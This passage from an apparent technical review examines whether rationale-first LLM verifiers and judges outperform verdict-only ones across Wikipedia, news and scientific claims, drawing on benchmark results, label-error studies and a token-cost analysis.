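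The verdict-only model's 21.7% on SciFact is too low to support Rao and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning drives generalization. Guessing would score about 50%, and reversing all the model's verdicts would give 78.3%, well above ThinknCheck's own 64.7%. Either the model separated supported claims from unsupported ones well but gave the opposite verdicts, or something went wrong with the labels or the output format. For example, if invalid outputs counted as errors and the valid ones were guesses, about 57% of the outputs must have been invalid. Rao and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant, but a significance test can't detect such a fault.

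MiniCheck-7B's 50.0% on SciFact is also suspicious, because a verifier that always gives the same verdict would score exactly that. ThinknCheck's 14.7-point lead may therefore be weak evidence of how well the two models handle scientific claims.

The LLM-AggreFact comparison has no such obvious fault, but its verdict-only model is unusually weak. Training on thousands of labelled claims improved it by only 1.8 points. AlignScore, which has about a third as many parameters and also writes no rationale, scores 12.9 points higher. The verdict-only model had the advantage of training on items from the benchmark's development set, which resemble the test items.

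The task also doesn't seem to demand much reasoning. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) analysed the same 24,100 rationales and found that most only involved finding a passage and matching it to the claim. However, the errors of a verifier trained on them differed sharply between general, scientific and mathematical claims. It would be surprising if writing out these steps raised a model's score by 20 points when it could learn the task without doing so.

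One possible explanation is the sampling temperature. Rao and colleagues ran their models at 1.0, the setting recommended for Gemma 3, so each verdict was drawn at random from the model's probabilities. Suppose a well-calibrated verdict-only model gives its more likely verdict a probability of 70% on every claim. It is right 70% of the time if it always outputs that verdict, but only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if it draws at random. This 12-point difference is about the size of the gap between the verdict-only model and AlignScore. A rationale-first verifier also draws at random, but it avoids most of the loss if nearly all the rationales it might write lead to the same verdict.

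Class imbalance may also have contributed. Rao and colleagues weighted the two labels to balance them in reinforcement learning. If they weighted each label by the inverse of its frequency, as is usual, the weights imply that about 79% of the training labels were "yes". A verdict-only student can reduce its training loss considerably by learning to favour "yes", but this does not improve balanced accuracy.

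Rerunning both models at temperature zero and counting invalid outputs would test most of these explanations. Until then, the 20.6-point gap is better evidence that this training recipe works for a small model than of how much a rationale helps.

ThinknCheck's small lead over MiniCheck-7B also depends on the quality of the labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) checked 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, most of them from LLM-AggreFact, and found that 6.7% were mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. Correcting or removing these items moved MiniCheck-7B from second to fifth among the verifiers ranked.

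ThinknCheck's results on a third test set don't suggest broad generalization. Rao and colleagues turned grade-school word problems into documents with one true and one false claim each, such as a claim about how much someone earns in a day. ThinknCheck was right 52.2% of the time, the verdict-only model 49.4% and MiniCheck-7B 51.3%, all close to the 50% expected from guessing. This makes ThinknCheck's domain spread across the three test sets about 26 points. Adding about a thousand scientific and arithmetic examples to its training raised its accuracy to 61.0% on the word problems and 66.4% on SciFact, but those domains were no longer new to it.

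### Trained rationales in mathematics

The case for trained rationales is stronger in mathematics, because a verifier that writes can redo the calculation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a customer who buys Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount for taking both. A proposed solution charges $8 for the pair instead of $16. A conventional verifier, a classifier trained to output only a score, gave this solution a 99.9% chance of being correct. The rationale-first verifier calculated the price of the pair, found the mistake, and gave the solution a 0.15% chance.

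They trained Gemma models on grade-school problems, using rationales from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and then had the models pick the best of many solutions to harder problems. The table shows how many problems were solved on four mathematics tests from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams.

| Test | A single solution | Picked by the classifier | Picked by the rationale-first verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
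| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The improvement over a single solution, which the paper's summary emphasises, comes mostly from having many solutions to choose from, and the classifier gets most of it too. The rationale-first verifier adds another 0.5 to 3.5 points. Its gains are larger on the subjects furthest from its training, as one would expect if rationales help a verifier generalize, but the last two tests have only 100 questions each.

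The verifier and the classifier also differed in more than the rationale. By default, the verifier wrote 32 rationales for each solution and averaged the probabilities of "yes", so checking 32 solutions took 1,024 rationales. On college mathematics, though, a single rationale per solution could beat the classifier. Zhang and colleagues also trained a closer control, which generated a "yes" or "no" in the same way as the rationale-first verifier but wrote no rationale. It did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, and the rationale-first verifier beat it substantially.

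Training mattered as well as writing a rationale. The small Gemma verifiers outperformed Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that Zhang and colleagues prompted to verify solutions with the same number of rationales. This is one of the few cases in which a student model surpassed its teacher, probably because Gemini had reference solutions when it wrote the training rationales but not when it judged solutions.

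### Stronger verdict-only training

Because ThinknCheck's control is weak, it leaves open how much a rationale adds when the verdict-only model is as good as its developers can make it. *TRACT* answers this question for judges that score responses from 1 to 5. Ordinary training treats the five scores as unrelated tokens, so if the right score is 1, it penalises predicting 5 no more than predicting 2. The alternative averages the scores, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, and penalises the squared distance between that average and the right score.

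The researchers trained Mistral-7B on about 100,000 examples with and without rationales. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's r) with the reference scores on four test sets. Only Feedback Bench comes from the same source as the training data.

| Training loss | Rationales | Feedback Bench | FLASK | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.890 | 0.355 | 0.429 | 0.279 | 0.488 |
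| Ordinary | GPT-4's | 0.872 | 0.413 | 0.463 | 0.480 | 0.557 |
| Squared error | None | 0.932 | 0.509 | 0.567 | 0.483 | 0.623 |
| Squared error | GPT-4's | 0.879 | 0.418 | 0.528 | 0.399 | 0.556 |
| Squared error | The model's own | 0.931 | 0.518 | 0.593 | 0.555 | 0.650 |

Rationales raised the average correlation by 0.069 with ordinary training. With the better loss, the best rationales raised it by only 0.027, and GPT-4's rationales lowered it. Changing the loss improved the verdict-only judge more than adding a rationale did.

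The remaining benefit appeared only on test sets from outside the training source. On Feedback Bench, rationales made no difference or lowered the correlation slightly, but the best rationales raised it by 0.009 on FLASK, 0.026 on Vicuna Bench and 0.072 on MT-Bench. The gap in correlation between the best and worst test sets narrowed from 0.449 to 0.413. This is some of the most direct evidence that trained rationales make a judge perform more evenly across datasets, though the effect is small, and Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench have only 320 responses each. All four sets consist of chatbot-style responses, so they differ from each other less than news and academic papers do.

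Training on GPT-4's rationales worked poorly because the student learned to rely on text that it couldn't write itself. On the training items, its root-mean-square error was 0.12 points after reading GPT-4's rationale but 0.63 after writing its own. To fix this, the researchers had the trained student write new rationales, paired each with the correct score even if the student had given a different one, and retrained the original model on these pairs. Both errors were then 0.45.

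This method keeps rationales that reach the wrong verdict instead of discarding them, so the judge learns how much to trust reasoning of the quality it will actually produce. It worked only with the squared-error loss. With ordinary training and scoring, the model's own rationales gave an average of 0.521, worse than GPT-4's.

### Successors tested on unfamiliar datasets

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger comparison than ThinknCheck for claims checked against documents. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on public data that did not come from their 12 test sets. These were 11 sets from LLM-AggreFact, plus HoVer, whose claims require facts from up to four Wikipedia articles. For each training item, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a long working text and a shorter explanation for the user. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of macro-F1 across the 12 test sets. The standard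 deviation is another measure of how unevenly a verifier performs.

| What the model learned to write | Training items | Average macro-F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 56.3 | 10.9 |
| Verdict | 52,268 | 79.1 | 6.1 |
| Explanation, verdict | 11,929 | 75.8 | 9.5 |
| Working text, verdict | 11,929 | 81.2 | 6.1 |
| Working text, explanation, verdict | 11,929 | 82.6 | 6.0 |
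| The same, then reinforcement learning | 28,643 | 86.4 | 4.6 |

In this study, verdict-only training improved the original model by almost 23 points, compared with 1.8 in the ThinknCheck study. Writing both texts added another 3.5 points over verdict-only training, using less than a quarter as many items. Scores rose on 11 of the 12 test sets, but by only 0.7 points on HoVer, where reasoning should have helped most because the task requires combining several facts. Most of the test sets have only about 90 items after Seo and colleagues cleaned them, so the average is more reliable than any single result.

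The rationale raised the verifier's average but barely changed the standard deviation, so it did not make the verifier more consistent across domains. The short explanation alone did worse than no rationale on both measures. An explanation that is good for a reader may omit steps that help the model, although the smaller training set could also account for some of the loss.

The final model, FaithLens, is much more even, but Si and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning to a verdict-only model, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement depended on writing a rationale. The choice of training items clearly mattered. Si and colleagues discarded the 40% of initial items on which DeepSeek's verdict disagreed with the label, which probably left too many easy cases. They therefore also kept an item only if using it as an example in the prompt helped the original model with at least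 half of a varied group of ten other items. Without this requirement, the final average fell by only 1.4 points, but the standard deviation rose from 4.6 to 6.4.

Seo and colleagues trained another verifier, ClearCheck, to answer either directly or after reasoning. According to Si and colleagues, its scores are about the same both ways. If so, a model can learn from rationales in training and then judge without writing them, at least on these benchmarks.

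Other recent work keeps the rationale and tries to improve it. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons for preferring one answer with those of human experts. In one example, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the right answer, but o3 noticed that the other answer exceeded the limit and never named the product, while o3-mini praised the right answer's emoji and clear labels and matched none of the experts' four reasons.

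They then trained a judge with a reward equal to the verdict score (1 or 0) multiplied by a score for how well its reasons matched the experts', so a right verdict with irrelevant reasons received no reward. Compared with rewarding only the verdict, this raised accuracy by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench, neither of which was a source of training data. *R-Align* (2026) uses a similar rule, with a second model deciding whether the rationale passes.

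A judge can have a good reason that the experts didn't mention, so matching human reasons is an imperfect target. *Judging the Justification* (2026) instead rewards rationales whose arguments are valid and well supported, and reports gains on both familiar and new kinds of data. In all three studies the comparison judges also wrote rationales, so the gains come from better reasons and do not show that a judge that writes rationales outperforms a well-trained one that doesn't.

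## Comparisons across encyclopedic, news and academic text

The ideal test of whether rationales make a verifier perform more evenly across kinds of text would be to run one verifier with and without a rationale on encyclopedic, news and academic claims, and report its precision and recall on each. Seo and colleagues come close to this by testing their verifier, ClearCheck, both answering directly and after reasoning, on 14 datasets that include Wikipedia, news and scientific claims. However, they report macro-F1 for each dataset rather than precision, and give no token counts.

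### One verifier with and without a rationale

ClearCheck is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each training item, a much larger Llama model wrote both a direct answer and a step-by-step rationale with an answer, and ClearCheck learned to produce either. The table gives its macro-F1 on six of the test sets. The SciFact scores use the original labels, and the others use labels that Seo and colleagues corrected.

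| Test set | Source of the text | Items | Verdict-only | Rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | Wikipedia | 90 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia | 90 | 86.6 | 87.8 |
| HoVer | Wikipedia | 281 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| CNN summaries | News | 83 | 86.3 | 87.2 |
| XSum summaries | News | 91 | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| SciFact | Scientific abstracts | 90 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

The rationale helped most on SciFact, but the gain there was 2.2 points, or about two claims. SciFact has so few items that a score near 85% has a 95% interval of about ±7 points. Across all 14 datasets, the rationale raised the score on six, lowered it on six and left two unchanged. The gap between the best and worst dataset was 26.5 points without a rationale and 27.6 with one.

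Precision for the whole collection can be calculated from the separate F1 scores that Seo and colleagues report for supported and unsupported claims. Of the claims that ClearCheck accepted, about 87.3% were truly supported when it answered directly and about 86.6% when it wrote a rationale first. Recall rose from about 83.7% to 84.9% with the rationale. Writing a rationale made ClearCheck slightly more lenient, but its overall macro-F1 was 83.8 either way.

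ClearCheck may gain so little from writing a rationale because it had already learned from rationales in training. A version that Seo and colleagues trained only on direct answers scored 80.9, 2.9 points below ClearCheck's direct answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about models without this training.

*MuSciClaims* (2025) reports precision for general-purpose models, but only on academic material. The judges receive claims from scientific papers and accompanying images, and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives results for the chemistry claims, first with only a decision and then with reasoning before the decision.

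| Judge | Precision of "supported" verdicts | Recall of supported claims | Recall of contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% → 46% | 86% → 74% | 11% → 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% → 49% | 91% → 82% | 25% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet | 49% → 53% | 85% → 87% | 38% → 48% |

These figures imply that the three classes are about equally common. If so, reasoning reduced the share of unsupported claims accepted from about 50% to 43% for GPT-4o-mini, from 53% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 44% to 39% for Claude. The two OpenAI models also rejected more supported claims. Counting "supported" as acceptance and the other two verdicts as rejection, balanced accuracy went from about 68% to 65% for GPT-4o-mini, from 69% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 70% to 74% for Claude. Precision alone would not have shown harm for any of the three judges.

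### Ordinary models and versions trained to reason

Seo and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Across all 14 datasets, macro-F1 rose from 81.2 to 82.9 for Qwen2.5 32B and from 78.1 to 81.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. But their prompt told every model to think step by step and show its reasoning before answering, so the ordinary models wrote rationales too. The gains therefore come from adding reasoning training to a prompted rationale, and don't show how judges perform without a rationale.

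The table gives macro-F1 on the corrected labels, first for the ordinary model and then for the reasoning version.

| Test set | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| REVEAL (Wikipedia) | 89.8 → 95.5 | 93.3 → 97.8 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia) | 77.1 → 81.8 | 83.1 → 82.1 |
| HoVer (Wikipedia) | 78.1 → 80.4 | 78.8 → 79.0 |
| CNN summaries (news) | 66.7 → 72.8 | 66.7 → 64.4 |
| XSum summaries (news) | 66.7 → 65.8 | 69.4 → 76.9 |
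| SciFact (scientific abstracts) | 93.3 → 92.2 | 92.1 → 94.4 |

Every model's scores on the three Wikipedia sets differ from each other by more than 10 points. Three of the four models score lower on SciFact than on REVEAL but higher than on the other two Wikipedia sets, though Qwen2.5 does so only by a narrow margin. Whether a claim comes from Wikipedia or from a scientific paper is evidently a poor predictor of how hard it is to check.

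Academic text was also one of the easier kinds for these models, but the much smaller ThinknCheck did worse on SciFact than on LLM-AggreFact, so which domains are difficult can depend on the verifier.

Across these six sets, the gap between the best and worst scores grew after reasoning training, from 26.6 to 29.7 points for Llama and from 26.6 to 33.4 for Qwen. The best scores rose, while each model improved on one of the news sets and got worse on the other. The CNN results are especially noisy because only 21 unsupported claims remained in that set after the corrections.

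### Too lenient on general text, too strict on science

A single score can hide errors of opposite kinds. Rao and Callison-Burch categorized the errors of ClaimTrace, a one-billion-parameter verifier that always writes a rationale before its verdict. On the general claims of LLM-AggreFact, its most common error was accepting a claim because the claim shared words with the document, which happened in 5.3% of all examples. In another 4.6%, ClaimTrace failed to combine information from several sentences.

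On SciFact, 41% of its errors came from overcaution, which means that it rejected a claim unless the document stated every part explicitly. For example, it rejected a claim about what the "1,000 genomes project" makes possible because the document did not mention the number of genomes. Another 33% involved negation or the order of events. (The general figures are shares of all examples and the SciFact figures are shares of errors, so their sizes can't be compared directly.)

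Accepting claims because of shared wording lowers a verifier's precision, while too much caution lowers its recall. A rationale that makes a verifier like this one stricter should therefore improve its precision on general claims but make it reject more supported claims in science. Overall accuracy could rise in the first domain and fall in the second, even if the rationale changed the verifier's behaviour in the same way in both.

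Something like this may have happened when Seo and colleagues changed their prompt. The first version told the model to accept a claim that the document strongly implied. The second required support for all the information in the claim, and added nine worked examples with reasoning. Both asked for a rationale before the verdict. On the original labels, the second prompt raised the HoVer scores of all 12 general-purpose models, by 5.4 points on average. It lowered the SciFact scores of ten of them, and the average SciFact score across all 12 fell by 2.0 points. The average gap between the two sets shrank from about 17 points to 10, partly because scores fell on SciFact, where the models had done better.

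The stricter wording may not be the only cause. Some of the worked examples came from Seo and colleagues' own data, which they built from linked Wikipedia articles. That data resembles HoVer, and examples of scientific claims might have produced a different pattern.

Newer judges also differ in how strictly they judge academic text. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 565 sentences that cite a scientific paper, each with an abstract. The models had to decide whether the abstract supported the sentence, contradicted it or did not contain enough information to tell.

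| Judge | Supported claims recognised | Contradicted claims recognised | Undecidable claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 86% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | – | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5.4 called a third of the supported claims undecidable, while Claude accepted a third of the undecidable claims as supported. LLM judges are therefore not always overcautious about scientific claims. Before adding a rationale in a domain where a judge performs poorly, a developer should find out which kind of error it makes there, because an instruction to check every detail would probably help Claude and hurt GPT-5.4.

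### Labels and base rates

Differences in judge performance between domains can come from the test rather than the judge. The share of correct items affects precision, and wrong labels limit the score any judge can reach. Documents may be long or omit the evidence, and claims may require specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning. A rationale could plausibly help a judge find evidence in a long document or work through several steps, but it can't change the share of correct items, fix wrong labels or supply facts the judge lacks.

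Base rates explain little of the variation in Seo and colleagues' results, because they sampled roughly equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims from each source. Label errors explain more. To find these errors, the researchers had four models judge every item and explain their verdicts. For the 40% of items where at least one model disagreed with the human label, three LLM judges then checked whether the explanation was complete, coherent and faithful to the document. Human annotators examined the 344 cases where all three judges approved the explanation.

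The annotators concluded that the label was wrong in 117 of these cases, the item was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in only 68. A written rationale was therefore useful for finding bad labels, even if it did little to improve the verdicts. But one in five of these well-rated explanations supported a clear mistake, so a good rationale did not prove that the verdict was correct. In nearly half of the mistakes, the model overlooked a detail in the claim.

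Label problems varied across datasets. The annotators removed only one of the 90 SciFact claims as ambiguous, compared with 10 of 100 from WiCE and 14 of 100 from ExpertQA. Cleaning the data raised the score of Qwen's reasoning version by 1.1 points on SciFact, 4.7 on HoVer and 7.9 on the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets combined. The gap between its SciFact score and its lower LLM-AggreFact score fell from 16.9 points to 10.1, so about two fifths of the apparent difference between domains had come from the labels.

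That estimate may be somewhat high. The annotators examined an item only if a model had disagreed with its label, so corrections could only bring labels closer to some model's verdict. Mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators remained. The annotators also found the task hard, and their first judgments agreed only 52.4% of the time.

Removing bad items also changed the base rates. The CNN set went from 47 supported and 47 unsupported claims to 62 and 21, because many claims labeled unsupported were actually supported or ambiguous. Precision on the corrected CNN set is therefore no longer comparable with precision on SciFact, which has 42 supported and 47 unsupported claims.

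### Long documents and missing evidence

Scientific claims often depend on details that an abstract omits, such as the experimental conditions or the size of an effect. A judge that sees only the abstract cannot find these details by writing a longer rationale.

Sadeghi and colleagues address this by giving the judge more text when it needs it. Their system first judges the claim from the abstract. If it can't decide, it retrieves the full paper where possible, selects up to two passages of about 5,000 tokens that are most similar to the claim, and judges again. It settled 67% of the claims from the abstract alone and got 86.7% right, 4.5 points more than the best model that used only abstracts, or about four of the 91 test claims. Full text was available for only 81% of the cited papers, so the system couldn't check every claim against the full paper.

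More text can also make the evidence harder to find. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tested this with 84 false scientific claims, giving GPT-5 either the full study or selected passages from it. The table shows how often GPT-5 called the claims incorrect.

| Prompt | Selected passages | Full study |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 42.5% | 32.5% |
| Detailed fact-checking instructions | 69.0% | 74.6% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-5 did worse when it read the whole study instead of selected passages, but with detailed instructions it did better. This suggests that a judge can use a long document if it is told what to look for, and asking it to locate the relevant passages first in its rationale could help in the same way. The benefit did not extend to Qwen3-32B, which did slightly better with selected passages (77.0%) than with the full study (73.4%) when given the detailed instructions.

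The improvement from the detailed instructions themselves is harder to interpret. Every claim in the test was false, so a prompt that just made GPT-5 reject more claims would have produced the same rise. Without true claims, the test can't measure how many GPT-5 would have wrongly rejected.

### Specialist knowledge

Citation checking isolates the role of knowledge better than most verification tasks. In the basic version of Kim and colleagues' test, the judge is given only a bibliographic entry and must decide whether the reference is genuine. It has no document to consult, so its verdict depends on memorized information and on whether the details look plausible.

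The main test uses references to papers from five machine-learning conferences, mostly published between 2021 and 2023. For comparison, Kim and colleagues used an earlier collection of citations that ChatGPT had written for literature reviews on 42 topics across the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences. Researchers had checked each citation by hand. Of the 341 suitable for the test, 172 were genuine. The table gives the results for machine learning first, then for the 42 topics. The last column shows the share of flagged references that would be wrong if 2% of all references were wrong.

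| Judge | False citations caught | Genuine citations flagged | Precision of flags at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% → 29% | 10% → 3% | 9% → 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% → 87% | 16% → 6% | 10% → 23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% → 85% | 41% → 29% | 4% → 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% → 98% | 53% → 86% | 3% → 2% |

Three of the four judges flagged fewer genuine references outside machine learning, but Qwen flagged nearly all of them. Judges therefore do not generally do worse outside machine learning, and which of the two domains has more genuine references flagged depends on the judge.

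The sets also differ in more than subject matter. The genuine references in the second set are journal articles that ChatGPT cited correctly, so they are probably well-known works that other models have also memorized. The false ones are mostly entirely invented, while the machine-learning set has more real papers with a wrong author or a slightly altered title. Claude detected 96% of the invented works in the second set but only 18% of the citations that gave a real article the wrong authors, although there were just 12 of these.

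In the machine-learning set, where about half of the references are false, 87% of Claude's flags are correct, compared with 10% in the table.

DeepSeek-R1 is the only judge in Kim and colleagues' main comparison that they describe as reasoning before it answers. It did little better than DeepSeek-V3.2, a similar model without reasoning training. R1 caught 90% of false machine-learning citations and flagged 62% of genuine ones, compared with 91% and 70% for V3.2. If 2% of citations were false, fewer than 3% of either model's flags would be correct. The shared prompt asked for the label before a brief reason, so both models gave the verdict first in their final answers. The two models also differ in more than reasoning, so the eight-point difference in false alarms is weak evidence that reasoning helped.

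The limits of reasoning are clearer on more recent papers. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged 86% of the references it gave an answer for when tested on genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has more recent training data, flagged only 12%. A judge that has never encountered a paper can reason about whether the title sounds plausible, but it can't tell from that whether the paper exists. In a small test on 100 entries, Kim and colleagues also found that larger thinking budgets did not improve F1 once the models had enough room to finish their answers.

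Access to bibliographic records can prevent errors that reasoning can't. When GPT-5.1 could search bibliographic databases, it flagged 4.5% of the genuine references on the 42 topics, down from 28.5%. On the machine-learning set, however, the same setup raised the false-alarm rate from 41% to 47%. Kim and colleagues found that judges with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though no single database is complete.

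A judge's prior knowledge should matter less when it receives the document it needs, but it can still affect the result. The judge may accept a familiar fact about a famous person without reading the Wikipedia passage carefully. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) pairs FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, with SciFact, partly because models are least likely to have memorised answers to SciFact's specialised biomedical claims. A judge may therefore do well on Wikipedia partly from memory, and without that advantage it would score lower on academic text even if it read both kinds of text equally well.

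### Several steps of reasoning

Rationales should help most with claims that take several steps to check. Existing benchmarks contain few such claims, which may be one reason the measured effects are so small. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the rationales that GPT-4o-mini wrote for nine of the LLM-AggreFact datasets and found step-by-step checking in at most about 0.9% of cases in any dataset. Their sample probably understates how difficult the claims are, because it leaves out those that GPT-4o-mini got wrong.

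The kind of reasoning required varied widely between the datasets. About half of the CNN claims required combining several pieces of information. Fewer than 1% required a rationale showing that the document didn't mention something, compared with more than 70% in FactCheck-GPT, a set of claims from ChatGPT's answers. These differences don't match the division between general and academic text.

Gains from written reasoning have been small on HoVer, although its multi-step claims should be a good test. Writing a rationale added 0.4 points to ClearCheck's score, reasoning training added 0.2 points for Qwen and 2.3 for Llama, and Si and colleagues' verifier gained only 0.7 points over verdict-only training. When Seo and colleagues added 25,200 synthetic multi-step claims to ClearCheck's training data, its HoVer score rose by about five points, more than any of these gains.

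Breaking the claim into questions is another way to guide the reasoning. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) tested this on WiCE and on BioNLI, a set of complex biomedical claims. For example, if the claim is that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928, simply asking which Bollywood film won presupposes that there were Oscars that year. The method uses a series of questions instead, starting with whether there was an Oscar in 1928 (the first ceremony took place in 1929). A reasoning model then receives the questions with the claim and the evidence, and gives a verdict.

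They ran each version with three differently worded prompts. The table gives the average balanced accuracy over the three, followed by the gap between the best and worst prompt.

| Version | WiCE (Wikipedia) | BioNLI (biomedical) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model alone | 76.8% (7.3 points) | 74.6% (5.2 points) |
| With simple questions | 79.8% (3.5 points) | 77.1% (1.5 points) |
| With presupposition-free questions | 79.2% (5.8 points) | 77.5% (1.8 points) |

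Without the questions, rewording the prompt moved the scores by five to seven points, while the two datasets differed by only about two. Comparing domains with a different prompt for each could therefore easily measure the effect of the prompts instead. Even when both datasets used the same prompt, the gap between them ranged from 1.1 to 3.1 points.

The questions improved accuracy by similar amounts in both domains and made the prompt's wording matter less, particularly on BioNLI. Most of the benefit came from breaking up the claim. Roy Dipta and Ferraro conclude that removing presuppositions helps consistently, but on WiCE, questions without presuppositions scored lower than simple questions for two of the three prompts. Having a model answer each question separately before the verdict often worsened the results, probably because errors in those answers carried over into the verdict.

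All of these versions used models trained to reason, so the experiment compares ways of directing reasoning and has no verdict-only condition. The benefit may not extend to weaker models. Serafeimidi (2025), in *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, compared eight prompts on 150 HoVer claims and 350 numerical claims checked by the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Asking the model to break claims into parts gave the lowest accuracy on the PolitiFact claims for both models tested, 54.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 49.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. On HoVer, Llama's accuracy was 63.3% with worked examples and 43.3% when it had to break claims into parts.

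The same thesis tested a basic prompt that asked for the label and then an explanation, and another that asked for step-by-step thinking. GPT-4o-mini scored between 63% and 69.4% on the PolitiFact claims with either prompt, so the order changed the score by about six points at most.

### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

A rationale that accompanies a correct verdict may not be the reason the verdict is correct. Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate the value of reasoning with a claim that water boils at 100°C and a document that gives the boiling point as 212°F. MiniCheck-7B, which writes no rationale, rejects the claim. Their small reasoning verifier accepts it, but its rationale first equates 100°C with 100°F before correctly converting it to 212°F. A reviewer auditing this verifier would have to check each step as well as the conclusion.

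Serafeimidi tested how well explanations reveal a bad verdict by adding a false hint to the prompt. When told that PolitiFact claims with other labels were false, GPT-4o-mini labelled 47% to 73% of them false under most of the prompts. Some of these verdicts would have been wrong without the hint too. An LLM rater still scored the explanations about 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to the evidence, almost the same as without the hint. Either the models found real evidence for the wrong label or the rater was too lenient, and in both cases the faithfulness score did little to reveal wrong verdicts.

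Comparing a judge's reasons with those of human experts is a stricter check, but a judge can also give a valid argument that differs from the experts'. *Beyond Verdicts* therefore evaluates explanations separately from verdicts. When an explanation departs from the experts' reasoning, it checks whether the explanation is still grounded in the study and sufficient to show that the claim is false. Applying the same check to Wikipedia, news and academic claims would help show whether a judge with similar scores on all three also reasons equally well about them.

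## What the extra tokens cost and when to pay for them

On encyclopedic, news and academic claims, writing a rationale first usually changes a verifier's scores by only a few points, so its price matters. Providers charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes. If a judge reads I tokens and writes O tokens each time, N judgments cost

cost = N · (p_in · I + p_out · O),

where p_in and p_out are the prices per token. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, use the same formula. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, list prices for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, whose output costs 5 to 6.25 times as much as their input.

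The table is for a judge that reads 1,500 tokens of instructions, document and claim, with output tokens assumed to cost five times as much as input tokens. Its unit is the price of one input token. The last column is based on $3 per million input tokens, the listed price of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What the judge writes | Output tokens | Cost per judgment | Relative cost | Cost of 10,000 judgments |
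|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 5 | 1,525 units | 1.0 | $46 |
| 150-token rationale, then verdict | 155 | 2,275 units | 1.5 | $68 |
| 2,000-token reasoning trace, then verdict | 2,005 | 11,525 units | 7.6 | $346 |

The rationale adds 750 units however long the document is, so its relative cost falls as the document grows.

| Tokens the judge reads | Relative cost with the rationale | Relative cost with the trace |
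|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.3 | 31.8 |
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

A short rationale more than triples the cost of checking a claim against a single paragraph. It adds only 7% when the judge reads 10,000 tokens, which is roughly how much text Sadeghi and colleagues' system takes from a full scientific paper. The trace figures for long documents may be too low, because a model with more to read may also reason for longer.

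### The cost of an avoided error

The cost of each avoided error is the extra cost per judgment divided by the fall in the error rate. If the 150-token rationale lowers the error rate from 15% to 13%, 100 judgments cost 75,000 extra units and contain two fewer errors. Each avoided error therefore costs 37,500 units, or about 11 cents at the price above.

The next table uses the same calculation to show how much the domain matters. It combines the cost of the 2,000-token trace with the accuracy that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge gained from its reasoning mode on RewardBench. A model that small would cost far less to run than the table assumes, so the differences between rows are more informative than the amounts.

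| Category | Fall in error rate | Units per avoided error | Dollars per avoided error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 19.0 points | 53,000 | $0.16 |
| Safety | 3.5 points | 286,000 | $0.86 |
| Ordinary chat | 1.0 point | 1,000,000 | $3.00 |

Whether $3.00 is too much depends on what an error costs. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) assume in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* that a human judgment costs $5 and an LLM judgment costs a cent or less. If every error leads to a $5 human check, the trace saves money even in ordinary chat. A developer who uses millions of verdicts as a training signal loses much less from each error and might pay for reasoning only in mathematics and code.

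How much a rationale lowers the error rate also depends on the share of items that are correct. Suppose again that a rationale makes a judge stricter, so that it accepts 85% of correct items instead of 90%, and 5% of incorrect items instead of 10%. If half the items are correct, the error rate stays at 10%. If only a tenth are correct, the error rate falls from 10% to 6%, and each avoided error costs 18,750 units. A stricter instruction might achieve the same result without a rationale, so a developer should try that first.

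### Why published overheads differ

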